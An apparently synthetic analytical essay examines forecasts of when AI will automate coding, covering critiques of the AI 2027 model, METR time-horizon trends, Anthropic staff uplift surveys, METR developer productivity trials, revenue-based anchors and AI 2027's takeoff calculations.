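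This means the faster-than-exponential runs depended very little on how capable AI was in 2025. They depended mainly on the first doubling time and on the 10%, which was a fixed number with no uncertainty in the original version. This doesn't prove that the curve is wrong, and titotal accepted that it might be a reasonable approximation over a short period.

titotal also thought the reasons given for the curve were weak. One was that companies were releasing models sooner after training than they used to, and the forecasters argued that correcting for this would strengthen the case for a faster-than-exponential trend. titotal pointed out that the correction would weaken it. If older models had waited months for release and newer ones hadn't, their release dates would be closer together than their training dates, making progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

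Once the model had added its allowance for AI speeding up research, the median faster-than-exponential curve also fit the past poorly, rising much more steeply than METR's data. titotal then showed that those data could do little to distinguish between forecasts. Two different curves, each with three parameters, fit METR's 11 points almost equally well, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months at the same date.

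Another complaint concerned a widely shared graph on the AI 2027 website, which showed a single faster-than-exponential line. Many readers took the line for the model's prediction, but the model hadn't produced it. Lifland said it was meant to give a rough sense of the forecast, and after comparing it with actual runs he agreed that it wasn't representative. By then people were already using it to judge the forecast. A commenter under tdo's post noted that the line reached 4 hours at the end of 2025, against GPT-5's 25 minutes, and considered this strong evidence against the model. The gap is good evidence against the line but weaker evidence against the model, because the model's runs varied widely.

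Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo acknowledged several mistakes and paid titotal $500 for finding them. They maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They first said the critique wouldn't move their median much, but later withdrew that claim. Their main reply was a challenge to produce something better. titotal had declined to offer another model, arguing that any such forecast would be very unreliable, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

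A simple alternative was to extend METR's long-run exponential, which titotal calculated would reach Jurkovic's requirement in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. So far this has been too slow. Doubling every 7 months from one hour in March 2025 gives about 7 hours in November 2026, and METR measured up to 27 hours. AI 2027's faster curve has been too fast, even without the allowance for AI's help. It takes the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to about 12 hours over the same 20 months, compared with the rough estimate of 5 hours above. A plain exponential with AI 2027's starting doubling time of 4.5 months gives about 5.5 hours, the closest of the three. This comparison relies on GPT-5's ratio between the two kinds of horizon and on METR's new tasks being comparable with its old ones, so it can't rule out a gentler upward bend than AI 2027's.

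The forecasters had already changed part of the model before the critique appeared. Lifland's revised version allowed for uncertainty in how much each doubling shortens, and most of its runs began as ordinary exponentials and bent upwards only at some later horizon. The revised version forecast the SC about two years later than the original. titotal welcomed the first change but saw no good reason for a bend that starts partway through. The AI Futures Model of December 2025 then made the curve a function of effective compute and still allowed it to bend.

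### How far the assumptions move the date

In the AI Futures Model, the "doubling difficulty growth factor" controls how the trend bends. It sets how much extra effective compute each doubling of the horizon needs compared with the doubling before. At 1 the trend is a plain exponential, below 1 it bends upwards, and above 1 it flattens out. The 10% in the worked example corresponds to 0.9. Thomas Kwa of METR found that this guess alone can shift the AC's forecast date by about two decades. With Kokotajlo's inputs, requiring a plain exponential delays the AC by about five years.

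Kwa concluded that nobody can estimate the factor well, because the time horizon is too loosely defined. His own forecasting model therefore leaves out time horizons. His objection has some merit. The factor describes how the difficulty of one-month tasks compares with that of one-year tasks, but nobody has run AIs on a large set of one-year tasks, and METR's data stop well short of the range that matters most.

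The horizon that an AC needs is just as hard to measure. Forecasters set it at a year or more, even though few individual coding tasks take that long, partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The contractors METR times are also new to each task, so a task that takes them two hours may take much less time for a company's own engineer who already knows the code.

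On the other hand, METR counts something as a long task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour problems, for example, count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of what a company's coders do in a year can probably be split up, and an AI could do that part with a time horizon far shorter than a year. The horizon required for the milestone depends on how much of the work can't be split up, and on how well the AI would have to do that work.

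In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Growth had been faster on METR's new task set, and the latest models, including Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon required for an AC from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

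From a one-hour horizon, reaching three working years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at 5.5 months each. Reaching one working year takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at 4 months each. Together, these changes bring the AC forward by 25 months, mostly because of the shorter doubling time. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they bring it forward by only 13 months. Kokotajlo's published median moved by about a year and a half, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

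Anyone can check the data behind the revised doubling time, but the change to the requirement was a judgement about one model, Opus 4.6. A forecaster less impressed by that model could reasonably have left the requirement at three years.

### Task lengths inside AI companies

Figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI offer some check on how benchmark horizons compare with horizons in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used these figures to compare the two at 80% success, estimating benchmark horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. For the same models, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

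Naam's larger figures compare the companies' internal horizons with the best model available anywhere on 1 September 2026. Its estimated horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies that AI could do real tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% reliability. (The 26.7 hours is Naam's reconstruction. Its closeness to METR's 27 hours, which is a 50% horizon, is a coincidence.)

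OpenAI's own accounts are more mixed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That fits METR's 27 hours much better than 12 minutes, but OpenAI gave no success rate.

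OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), examined where its coding agents still perform unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported from the follow-up that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That puts OpenAI's internal 50% horizon at roughly two to four hours or a little less, so METR's figure is about 7 to 14 times as long. The gap is still big, but much smaller than Naam's.

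The choice of success rate explains much of the difference. In OpenAI's data, success seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% greatly shortens the horizon. The type of work also matters a great deal. According to Udinmwen, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (the running of trained models). When success depends this much on the kind of task, a single length in hours, whether METR's or OpenAI's, is a poor summary of what an AI can do.

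Naam's addendum responds to three objections, including that the Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure to convert into horizons and that Anthropic, which has published less detailed data, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead would affect the ratios of 133 and 177, which compare the best model anywhere with what OpenAI and Google use, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each model with itself.

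The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. METR checks that its tasks can be done, whereas a researcher may ask an AI to fix a bug that isn't in the code or to get a hopeless idea to work. If one request in ten is impossible, an AI has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if one in five is impossible, it has to succeed at all the others. A modest share of impossible requests could therefore shrink an 80% horizon to minutes while having much less effect on a 50% one.

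A fixed gap between benchmark and real tasks would have a limited effect on the AC's forecast date, because forecasters already require a long benchmark horizon to allow for it, though the horizon they require may still be too short. At Naam's ratio of 33, an AI that met Kokotajlo's one-year requirement could do real tasks of about 60 hours with 80% reliability. At a ratio of 133, it could do tasks of only 15 hours, which seems too short for an AI that has to replace a whole coding staff. Raising the requirement 33-fold would add about five doublings, or 20 months if each takes 4 months.

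A growing gap would be more serious, because the benchmark trend would then be little help in predicting when AI could do the real work. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict. But four months is only about one doubling. Researchers also tend to hand over harder work as their tools improve, which lowers the success rate at any given task length. OpenAI reported in its September account that agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks, which supports this, but that they were also succeeding more often.

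The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts depend less on time horizons than Naam's criticism suggests. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used several simple extrapolations alongside the AI Futures Model. These were based on the share of Anthropic's work that AI had automated, how much more Anthropic's staff said they were getting done, and estimates of AI's research taste, rather than on the time-horizon trend.

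## Dating the milestone from engineers' speed-up and from revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two ways of estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) needs. One extrapolates coding uplift, and the other the leading AI company's revenue. The forecasters wanted alternatives to time horizons because they couldn't say what horizon an AC would have, or agree on how sharply the trend would bend. The project had already written, when discussing its April update, that a solid trend in uplift would be much better evidence than METR's time-horizon trend.

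The model now uses time horizon, uplift and revenue as anchors. Each gives its own estimate of how capable an AC has to be, and so its own date. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead each choose how to weight the three, and the model combines them into one forecast. Uplift gets the most weight because the forecasters think they know roughly what uplift an AC would bring, but not what its time horizon or revenue would be, and because they expect uplift to grow more steadily than time horizons. Its main drawback is that it is harder to measure.

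### The three-parameter model

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is the uplift minus 1. In their simplest version of the method, Lifland and colleagues assume that this gain doubles at a steady rate. Going from 1.5x to 2x is one doubling, because the gain goes from 0.5 to 1, and going from 2x to 3x is another. If *U* is today's uplift, *A* is the uplift at which AI becomes an AC, and *T* is the doubling time, the wait is

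*T* × log₂[(*A* − 1) / (*U* − 1)].

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20x at the AC. The gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026 puts the AC around May 2028.

| Change to Kokotajlo's medians | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 months |
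| 4x today, doubling every 3.5 months | 2.7 | 9 months |
| 1.2x today | 6.6 | 33 months |
| 1.04x today | 8.9 | 44 months |
| 32x needed for an AC | 5.0 | 25 months |
| Doubling every 7 months | 4.2 | 30 months |

Lowering today's uplift, which ought to be the easiest of the three numbers to find out, from 2x to 1.04x delays the AC by almost two years if nothing else changes. The model is especially sensitive to uplift values near 1. The difference between 1.04x and 1.2x moves the AC by about a year, though an engineer would find it hard to notice at work.

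Kokotajlo reached his 2x figure by combining several sources. He treated 1.04x, from a METR experiment, as something like a lower bound. He also drew on a 4x figure from an Anthropic staff survey and a private estimate of 1.7x by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt's estimate covered all the labour in AI research, so the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher.

### How much uplift an AC implies

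A requirement of 20x seems odd, since an AC by definition only has to match a staff working without AI. In the earlier example, a company's output rises from 100 units to 250 when its coders work with an AC, an uplift of only 2.5x.

The AI Futures Model gives a much higher figure because some coding tasks are far harder for AI than others. By the time AI can do the hardest tasks, it has long been doing the easy ones quickly and in bulk. If AI takes over 95% of the engineers' work and they spend all their time on the remaining 5%, they can do 20 times as much of it as before.

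The full model calculates the uplift at the AC, with a median of 32x. The forecasters expect the true figure to be a little lower, because the model leaves out work that AI can do, but less efficiently than people. Suppose AI beats engineers at 97% of coding tasks and needs twice the resources for the other 3%. A company could probably manage without its engineers, so the AI might already be an AC, at a lower uplift than the model would calculate.

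A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected to the whole approach because uplift measures how much AI adds to the work of human coders, while an AC has to work without them. If AI did 95% of the work and could never do the rest, uplift would level off at 20x and the company would still need its engineers.

The full model assumes this can't happen. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%, so at some level of capability AI can do them all. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always be better at some important task, which the forecasters consider unrealistic. They are probably right in the long run, but it's still unclear how long the last few per cent will take. Halstead suspects that progress on those tasks may depend on "epistemics and alignment", roughly whether the AI judges correctly what is true and does what engineers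 want. If those improve more slowly than technical skill, the uplift trend could slow just before the AC.

The full model also uses uplift differently from the simple one. Its component for combining human and AI coders has three unknowns: today's uplift, the spread of difficulty across coding tasks, and the capability level at which AI can do all of those tasks (the AC level). When the anchor is time horizon or revenue, the AC level comes directly from that anchor. In uplift mode, the forecaster instead enters how fast the gain is doubling today. For a given spread of difficulty, only one AC level fits both today's uplift and its growth. The model then uses its projection of effective compute to estimate when AI will reach that level.

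Well before the AC, the result is close to the simple model's steady doubling. As the AC approaches, each doubling takes less time, because every new task that AI takes over leaves engineers with less remaining work to concentrate on. The full model also allows for changes in how fast effective compute grows, including those that AI causes by speeding up research.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

The doubling time comes mainly from surveys in which Anthropic asked its staff how much more productive AI made them. The answers rose from 1.25x in September 2025 to 4x in April 2026. The gain therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, in about seven months, doubling every two months.

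Lifland and colleagues lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months. The 4x figure is for Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's long-run capability trend. They treated the model as if it had appeared five or six months later, when by their figures the trend would have reached its level. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time again, to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

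The starting figure comes from six of the seven researchers who described their experience with the model in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. They estimated gains of 15%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and about 100%, for a median of 25%. The 4x figure, however, is a geometric mean, and the geometric mean of the six earlier answers is about 1.35x. Starting from 1.35x lengthens the corrected doubling time from 3.5 months to 4. Another Anthropic staff survey found a 50% gain, and starting from 1.5x makes the doubling time nearly 5 months, which is also Kokotajlo's figure.

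Anthropic also changed whom it asked. For Claude Opus 4.5, it recruited mainly from the 30 employees who used its coding tool the most. For Opus 4.6, it included staff from general research and maintenance roles, because heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate. The estimates for Opus 4.6 ranged from a 30% gain to a 700% gain. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the distribution of estimates as wide and gave no sample size, but a footnote in a survey report by METR (2026) describes the survey as a 130-person poll on the company's Slack.

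| Claude model and date | Who answered | Reported productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 7 researchers, 6 with a number | Median 1.25x |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users | Median 2x, mean 3.2x |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff in a wider range of roles | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 130-person poll | Geometric mean about 4x |

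The median didn't change between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but the broader sample may have hidden an improvement. A trend through these four points partly reflects how Anthropic chose its respondents.

Staff may also overrate a model when they answer quickly. In the Opus 4.6 survey, 5 of the 16 staff first answered that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, either already or within three months of further work on its tools. When Anthropic contacted them, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different standard or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic didn't describe a similar follow-up for the 4x figure. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's survey results were little evidence of how risky the models were. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted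 one missing answer as a "no".

Kokotajlo accepts that the staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argues that this needn't affect the doubling time. If people always report twice the true gain, the reported gain still doubles when the true one does. The argument fails if the exaggeration grows, and there is good reason to expect it to, because as AI gets better, people use it for tasks they would never have bothered to do by hand. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Measured by time, that person is 3.9 times as productive (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), even if nobody much needed the website. As AI speeds up more such tasks, the gap between the time saved and the value produced widens.

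METR tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. The sample may be unrepresentative, because METR recruited many respondents through its own contacts and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. METR also examined the seven people who reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

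The respondents also put the increase in the value of their work at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x by March 2027. The first two figures imply that the gain doubled about every 7 months, which would put the AC 30 months away instead of 21. Their forecast for the following year implies a much slower doubling time of about 20 months. Few of the respondents work at leading AI companies, and they were recalling the 2025 figure and guessing the 2027 one, but their answers give little support to a doubling time of 3.5 months.

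Greenblatt did not believe the 4x figure. In April 2026 he roughly estimated for Redwood Research that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having all its technical staff work 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. He wrote that if the true figure for all staff were 4x, his median for the AC would move from four years away to about 1.3 years away. The change is smaller in the three-parameter model, where going from 1.55x to 4x at a 5-month doubling time makes the forecast about a year earlier.

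Part of the disagreement may be over what "four times as productive" means. It could mean that the staff would need four times as long to repeat last week's work without AI, that AI is worth as much as having four times as many staff, or that it is worth as much as having the same staff do everything four times as fast. Greenblatt considers a faster staff much more valuable than a proportionally larger one. Anthropic hasn't published the question it asked.

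### METR's productivity trials

METR's experiments avoid the problem of self-reports by comparing how long people take with and without AI, although the participants were open-source developers, not an AI company's engineers. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour. The developers listed real tasks on projects where they had worked for five years on average. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers defined each task before the toss, they couldn't appear more productive just by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

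With AI, the tasks took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%), an uplift of about 0.84x. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. That would be an uplift of 1.25x, the same as the median in Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 survey. The three-parameter model doesn't work for an uplift below 1, because the gain is negative and stays negative however many times it doubles.

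The trial doesn't show that Anthropic's staff were also slower with AI. The projects were large and mature, averaging over a million lines of code, and had high standards that the developers knew very well. Fewer than half of the developers had used the study's main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, several of them specific to this kind of work. The trial is still relevant to the surveys because it shows how much experienced people can misjudge their own speed, in this case by about 40 percentage points.

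A larger follow-up with better tools began in August 2025. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. For those 10, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. The savings correspond to uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x, and the second is Kokotajlo's lower bound.

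METR thinks these estimates are too low because the experiment missed many of the people and tasks for which AI helped most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

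*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis from March 2026, tried to fill in the missing tasks and developers with values that deliberately lean towards high speed-ups. This raised the estimated speed-up from about 6% to about 20%. That is still far below Kokotajlo's 2x, but his estimate is for mid-2026, when the tools were better, and for companies whose engineers use AI constantly.

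### Merged code as a check

Anthropic's 8-fold increase in merged code since 2021–2024 points to a higher uplift than Kokotajlo's estimate. Kwa calculated the implied increase in coding speed, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If they still do, they now code 8 times as fast. If coding now takes 17% of their time, they code 23 times as fast, and if it takes 83%, they code 4.8 times as fast.

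Some of the extra code is padding. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's central figure of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's increase from 8-fold to about 4.4-fold. With Kokotajlo's other medians, an uplift of 4.4x today would put the AC 12 months away.

If AI speeds up high-stakes code much less than low-stakes code, the average speed-up exaggerates how close AI is to replacing engineers, because an AC has to write both. Kwa also modelled this possibility. In the cases he finds plausible, low-stakes code is written 9 to 45 times as fast and high-stakes code only 2 to 4 times as fast, but he assumed the size of this difference rather than measuring it.

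The growth of merged code also gives an estimate of the doubling time, without relying on self-reports. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The increase over the old level doubled every 2.7 months on average, but the doubling time lengthened to about 5.5 months between the last two quarters. Kwa argues that padding can't explain much of this growth, because AI was already writing most of the code when it began.

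### The revenue method

The revenue method is based on the idea that customers pay more for more capable AI. The AI Futures Project relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and scores have recently risen by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend the curve relating revenue to score, guess the leading developer's revenue when it has just built an automated coder (AC), and read off the corresponding score.

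Suppose the leading company earns $50 billion a year and would earn $1 trillion a year when it reached the AC. Its revenue would have to grow 20-fold, which corresponds to 19.5 points on the index and would take about 16 months at the present pace of tenfold a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon, and use a median of fivefold to sevenfold a year. At sixfold a year, the same growth would take about 20 months.

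Relating revenue to capability instead of to the calendar lets the forecast account for a shortage of data centres or for AI speeding up research, but it still leaves out much of what determines revenue. Even if its AI doesn't improve, a company can earn more by using more of its chips to serve customers and fewer for research, or by raising its profit on each answer. The forecasters acknowledge both problems, and add that revenue might not grow exponentially with capability even if chip use and profit per answer stayed the same. They allow for this only through their choice of numbers.

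The required revenue is the weakest part. In the spring, the AI Futures Project had suggested the combined income of all software engineers as one benchmark. But an AC only has to replace one company's coders. The company could have an AC for months before selling it, or before customers had reorganised their work to use it. The company could also earn enormous sums from customers who don't use AI for coding.

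If growth is steady, a tenfold mistake about the required level moves the date by a similar amount in all three methods. The shift is about 13 months for time horizons that double every 4 months, about 15 months for revenue that grows 6-fold a year, and about 17 months for uplift that doubles every 5 months. Uplift's advantage is that a tenfold mistake is less likely. Forecasters can disagree about whether the required uplift is 20x or 32x, but 200x would be hard to defend. By contrast, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic once chose required time horizons of ten years and six weeks in the same forecast.

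### Does the agreement mean anything?

All three methods gave similar dates for the AC, which surprised the forecasters. Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs for each method without working out the dates they implied, and he took the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident.

The agreement between the three methods is some evidence for the dates they give, because each uses different data. The time-horizon method uses METR's task times, the speed-up method uses staff surveys, and the revenue method uses company accounts. A flaw in one source, such as a badly chosen set of tasks, wouldn't affect the others. If such a flaw had put the time-horizon method off by ten years, the other two would probably have given different dates.

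However, all three methods estimate a capability level and then enter it into the same model, which uses the same projections of computing power and the same assumptions about how AI speeds up research. If investment in chips fell sharply, all three dates would move later.

The inputs aren't independent either, because each method needs a guess about the level an AC would reach, and the same person makes all three. Someone who feels that automated coding is about two years away can easily choose a reasonable-seeming horizon, uplift and revenue that give that date, without doing any arithmetic. The forecasters admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift estimates. Kokotajlo's doubling time is based partly on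 Lifland's opinion.

The three forecasters also disagree much more than Kokotajlo's three methods do. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues published these forecasts for the AC, after each had adjusted the model's results by hand.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
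| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are more than two years apart, although both had the same data, model and three anchors. Much of the difference comes from their own judgement in choosing inputs and adjusting the results. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 was too confident, so he lowered it to 60%.

A better test would have different people set the required horizon, uplift and revenue, each without seeing the others' choices or the resulting dates. Any agreement between the dates would then be much less likely to reflect one person's general sense of how fast AI is moving.

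## The AI 2027 method: years of human work divided by a speed-up

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast begins with automated coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a company builds the first Superhuman Coder (SC) in March 2027, as in the scenario. They estimated how many years human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, then divided those years by how much AI would speed up the work. Their median estimate for the time from SC to superintelligence (ASI) was about a year.

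### Calculating the calendar time

In the human-only case, the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed, and nobody may train an AI with more compute than the superhuman coder (SC) took. Because training compute doesn't grow, software is the only source of progress in this forecast. The speed-up is the number of weeks it would take without AI to make the software progress that takes one week with it.

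| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% interval) | Forecast date (80% interval) | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman Coder (SC) | 5x | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | 25x | 19 (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
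| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | 250x | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | 2,000x | – | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

AI keeps improving between milestones, so the speed-up rises along the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland made it rise exponentially, which means that each equal share of the work multiplies it by the same factor. If a gap takes *H* human-only years and the speed-up goes from *a* to *b*, the calendar time in years is

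*H* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. From SC to SAR, *H* is 4, *a* is 5 and *b* is 25. The result is 4 × 0.16 / 1.61, or 0.4 years, which is a little under five months. The first two years of human work take 3.3 of those months and the last two take only 1.5.

Most of the calendar time passes while the speed-up is still low, so the starting value matters more than the final one. The gap takes 7.5 months if the speed-up at the SC is halved from 5x to 2.5x, but 6.3 months if the speed-up at the SAR is halved from 25x to 12.5x.

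The same formula gives 3.6 months from SAR to SIAR and 1.9 months from SIAR to ASI. Altogether, AI does 118 years of human research in about ten months. The simulation's median for ASI is a few months later because the estimates of human-only years have very long upper tails.

### Where the speed-ups come from

An SC does coding tasks at least 30 times as fast as the best engineer, and Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that the coding part of research would go about 100 times as fast. But experiments would still take time to run, and people would still have to choose them and interpret the results. They therefore estimated how much abundant coding would help a company use its chips better. The company could give most of its chips to the most important team for a while, because that team would no longer leave them idle while it wrote code (a gain of 1.5x to 3x). It could also run smaller experiments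 (1.2x to 2x), catch bugs before they ruin a run (1.2x to 2x) and test more variables at once (1.1x to 1.5x). Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied these gains, made a small deduction for the blind spots that identical copies share, and got 5.8x, but settled on 5x.

When Kokotajlo and Lifland extended this breakdown to the SAR, they got 417x. They thought that was far too high and instead used two estimates that drew on surveys, 26x and 24x. Since the method gave 417x where they believed the figure was about 25x, it is weak support for the 5x at the SC. They list this as a reason 5x may be too high, but they also note that they had left out an SC's ability to help somewhat with choosing experiments.

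The forecasters began their 26x estimate with a company whose researchers all work 30 times as fast. With the same chips, these researchers have only a thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their thinking. Six AI safety researchers had given a median estimate that they would work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of their compute. The forecasters lowered this to 40% for leading AI companies, whose research needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. At 22% of the 30-fold speed-up, research is about 7 times as fast. (The extrapolation contains a small arithmetic mistake and should give 26%, or nearly 8 times.) The forecasters then multiplied the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best, and roughly halved the result for lack of diversity.

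The 24x estimate started from guesses by five current or former employees of leading AI companies about how fast progress would be with 30 copies of everyone, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5x to 20x, with a geometric mean of about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the mean, because the question covered all AI progress and they wanted software progress alone, then multiplied the result by the same 2.5.

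The forecasters were surprised at how closely the two estimates agreed. But both use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median estimate was that a company where everyone was as good as its best researcher would do research 6.25 times as fast as one where everyone was average. The forecasters took the square root of that, 2.5, because a real company is already somewhere in between.

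The later speed-ups depend on estimates from the same eight people, who put the difference between the best and the median researcher at 3.25x when counting only research taste. A SIAR is two such steps above a SAR, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so its speed-up is about 10 times the SAR's, or 250x. By the same reasoning, ASI would be about 18 times as fast as a SIAR, but the forecasters lowered this to 8 because they expected diminishing returns.

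The simulation varied the human-only years but kept every speed-up fixed, so the date ranges in the table leave out much of the uncertainty. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the SAR's speed-up at 26x, with a 90% interval from 8x to 139x. If the later speed-ups change in proportion, the path from SC to ASI takes about 25 months at 8x and about four months at 139x, compared with ten months at 26x.

### Where the human-only years come from

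For the step from SC to SAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what an SC might still lack. They gave a 15% chance that it would lack nothing and already be a SAR, and a 25% chance that it would need new training exercises but no more compute, which would take human engineers about two years. They gave a 30% chance that the exercises would need much more compute than the SC did, so the company would first have to make its algorithms more efficient, which would take about five years. They gave the remaining 30% to a scientific obstacle, such as learning from far fewer examples or without checkable answers, which would also take about five years to overcome.

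They didn't expect such obstacles to take decades, because AI researchers had overcome many similar ones in the previous ten years. They also argued that anything serious enough to prevent a SAR in 2027 would probably have prevented an SC too. This second argument is less convincing when the obstacle is a lack of checkable answers, because that is a much smaller problem in coding than in directing research.

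Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated the later gaps with a formula for diminishing returns. They assumed that by the time AI matched the company's median researcher, the field would have done the equivalent of 10 years of research at its 2025 pace, and that humans would need 5 more to reach the SAR. That would increase total research by half, from 10 years to 15. The step from SAR to SIAR is twice as large, so total research has to grow by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which gives the 19 years in the table.

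The result is very sensitive to the 5-year estimate. If that step takes 10 years, the next takes 60. The forecasters' 80% interval for it was 1 to 25 years, which is why the interval for the next step is 2.3 to 380 years. By the final step the upper end is a million years, which the forecasters considered probably too high. The model adds no new chips, so a company whose software research stalls stays stalled, and the forecast allows for ASI either within months or not this century.

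The parameter *r* summarises these returns as the number of times AI's research speed-up doubles each time total research doubles. In a December 2025 comparison with its newer model, the AI Futures Project reported that the AI 2027 forecast had used an *r* of 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another. The table gives nearly the same values. From SAR to SIAR, total research goes from 15 years to 34, or 1.2 doublings, while the speed-up rises tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, so *r* is about 2.8. From SIAR to ASI, total research goes from 34 years to 129 and the speed-up rises eightfold, so *r* is about 1.56.

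When *r* is 2.77, total research has to grow 1.28-fold for the speed-up to double. The next doubling takes 1.28 times as much work, but AI now works twice as fast, so it takes only 1.28/2 = 0.64 times as long. In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. For an *r* of 1.56 the ratio is 0.78. If one doubling takes two months, the next two take 1.3 and 0.8 months at the higher *r*, or 1.6 and 1.2 at the lower.

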